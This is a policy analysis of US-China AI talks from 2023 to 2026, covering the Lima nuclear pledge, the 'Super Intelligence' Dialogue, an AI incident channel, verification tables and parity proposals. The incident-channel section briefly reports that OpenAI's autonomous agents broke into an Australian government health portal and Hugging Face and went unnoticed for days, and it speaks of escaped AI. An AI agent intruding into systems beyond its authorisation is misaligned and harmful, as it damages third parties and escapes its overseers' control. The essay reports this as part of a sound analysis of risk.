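Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how the two sides approached these early talks differently. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated AI as a problem of national security and technology governance. China also brought in its economic planning and industry ministries, and seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

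In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement, which was the first between the two presidents to limit AI's military role. Neither government can check whether the other keeps to it. It also does not address the fear that AI will make a disarming strike possible, because a president could order such a strike after AI had located every Chinese launcher and still be keeping the promise.

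Fear could also make the promise harder to keep. A government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders might, like the Soviet Union, want a system that would retaliate automatically.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is an easy subject for the two governments because neither has to admit that it fears the other.

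After Reuters reported plans for the talks in July, Chinese state media and commentators concluded that Washington wanted them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Some of this commentary was aimed at a domestic audience, but it shows how an offer meant to reduce tension can look like weakness.

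The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry announced it without giving any details (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had used the trade talks to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents endorsed the talks and the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. Each government then published its own list of results. The White House text is in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the part on AI also in Berkowitz (2026), and the Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

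| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
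| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for talks that include Russia | Not mentioned |

The White House and Chinese texts say almost the same thing about AI, apart from the name. The White House reported an agreement to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list neither mentions the agreement nor uses the term. The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and the Dialogue is not a negotiation over superintelligence.

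The words that matter most to the Chinese leadership may be outside the agreement's AI item. In May the two countries agreed to build a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The September version added "respect". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that respect includes accepting the social system each side has chosen, and that fairness includes not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages" (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*). Read that way, Washington had agreed not to threaten the party's rule or seek a decisive lead. But the White House text defines neither word, and the administration still says it aims for dominance in AI.

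### The incident channel

The channel could help keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government health data portal and Hugging Face. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Berkowitz said in September that it was unclear what would count as an incident.

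A warning is more reassuring when it comes early. Suppose Chinese investigators trace an intrusion to an American laboratory and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect that Washington would report a real accident before they found it 60 per cent of the time, and would falsely report an attack as an accident that early 5 per cent of the time. An early call would then cut their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to about 8. A call made after China complained would barely change that estimate, because an attacker would also say it was an accident.

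The channel could also make matters worse. With the same numbers, the chance of an attack rises to 70 per cent if no call comes. But Washington might not call because the company had not noticed its own agents. OpenAI reportedly failed to notice its own for days.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum may matter more than an AI channel once ships or aircraft are involved.

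### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session of the Dialogue, so it is not clear whether officials exchanged anything. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details. Trump said it was positive to have safeguards, at least minimal ones, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*).

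Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

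If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined "major", and a person who approves every target a machine suggests would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Each side would also find it hard to check the other's compliance, because a software update might let a weapon that needs human approval operate without it.

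The United States had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials will probably learn more about American intentions from the new rule than from the Dialogue. A commentary from Tsinghua University warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments match their actions to their stated aims.

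The Dialogue is easier to interrupt because it is part of the trade talks. The trade truce expires in January, and China has suspended security talks over unrelated disputes before, as in July 2024, when it stopped nuclear arms control consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office.

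### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI development would need some way for each side to see whether the other was complying.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many advanced chips a country has, and whether large numbers are missing | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what the known ones are doing |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether a declared site does what its owners say | Undeclared sites |
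| Monitoring training | Whether a training run used more computing than the agreement allows | Better algorithms that need less computing |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret plans that leave no physical trace | Projects whose staff are too frightened or too loyal to talk |

Satellites cannot yet rule out a hidden site with close to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although such a site would be hard to conceal. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would need about six days to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and training the best models now takes far more computing. But a state that started from a stolen model could skip the original training and use the hidden chips to improve it.

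No method would show what a government intended to do with its AI. Inspectors could confirm that China had stayed within a limit and still not know whether it planned to exceed it the following year.

Katzke and Futerman reply that verification can be far from perfect if both states prefer restraint. How reliable it must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that China is holding back, and inspections would find a secret project 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, that chance rises to about 71 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.7), which is well above the table's one-in-nine threshold but below the 90 per cent required in the other example. Inspections that would find a secret project 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 91 per cent, just enough to meet the higher threshold.

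Three rounds of the weaker inspections would raise the chance of finding the project to 94 per cent, but only if each round were independent of the others. Inspectors who returned to the same declared sites each time would learn little after the first visit.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance often exposes military secrets too. Drawing on their argument, Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian AI are so mixed together. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to be separate from the rest of the economy and to need the very largest data centres. States could help protect military secrets by not running military AI at those sites.

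That claim was easier to believe in December 2024, when it was written. Companies now use the models they sell to help build the next ones, often on the same chips that serve customers. Even an inspector who saw the whole process might find it hard to say when ordinary product development had become an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Doubts about enforcement

Katzke and Futerman think both states prefer restraint, so they expect a treaty to need little enforcement. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting, a treaty would need some penalty, and Washington has already used its strongest peaceful one by restricting chip exports. It could offer to relax those controls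 and threaten to restore them. China could do the same with rare earths, which American industry needs.

Americans who doubt that China would comply can point to September 2015, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Chinese hacking of American firms fell for a time, but in 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Chinese sceptics can cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Inspections cannot settle their doubts about whether the next president will honour an agreement.

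Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

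### Staying level

The two countries would need less trust in each other if neither could pull far ahead. Mazarr proposes that both formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States keep investing enough that it never falls decisively behind. He does not think the promises would be enough on their own. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so a country that fell slightly behind would have time to respond.

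A rough balance would make Beijing feel safer but Washington less safe. In the earlier invented examples, a Chinese leader put the overall danger from American superintelligence at about 0.08, and an American leader put the danger from China at 0.024. If each instead saw a 25 per cent chance of the rival pulling well ahead, the Chinese figure would fall to about 0.03 and the American figure would rise to 0.06. Washington might still gain overall if Beijing then became less likely to attack, but a president would find that hard to explain to voters.

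Balance is also hard to define. The United States has several times China's computing power, but their best public models are only months apart. If each government needed a three-month lead to feel safe, they could never both feel safe, and pursuing that lead would produce the race that parity was meant to prevent. A close contest may also be the most dangerous kind, because either side would risk falling behind if it paused for safety.

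Sharing the benefits is another way to make losing less frightening. The leading country could promise its rival medicines, cheap energy or part of the income from superintelligence. In the trust dilemma, a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. If a share of the benefits raised that payoff to 1.5, holding back would be better than racing, which gives it 1, as long as the state was more than two-thirds sure that the winner would keep its word. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defence, and the winner of this race would have even less need to honour a promise. Money would also not reassure Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence to remove them from power.

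Some writers go further and propose a single international project to build superintelligence, so that no country would own it. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

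A deal on AI would probably meet the same dispute. Washington would want inspectors inside Chinese data centres before it shared its models or lifted its chip controls. Beijing would want the chips first, because inspections might show the Americans how far behind China was.
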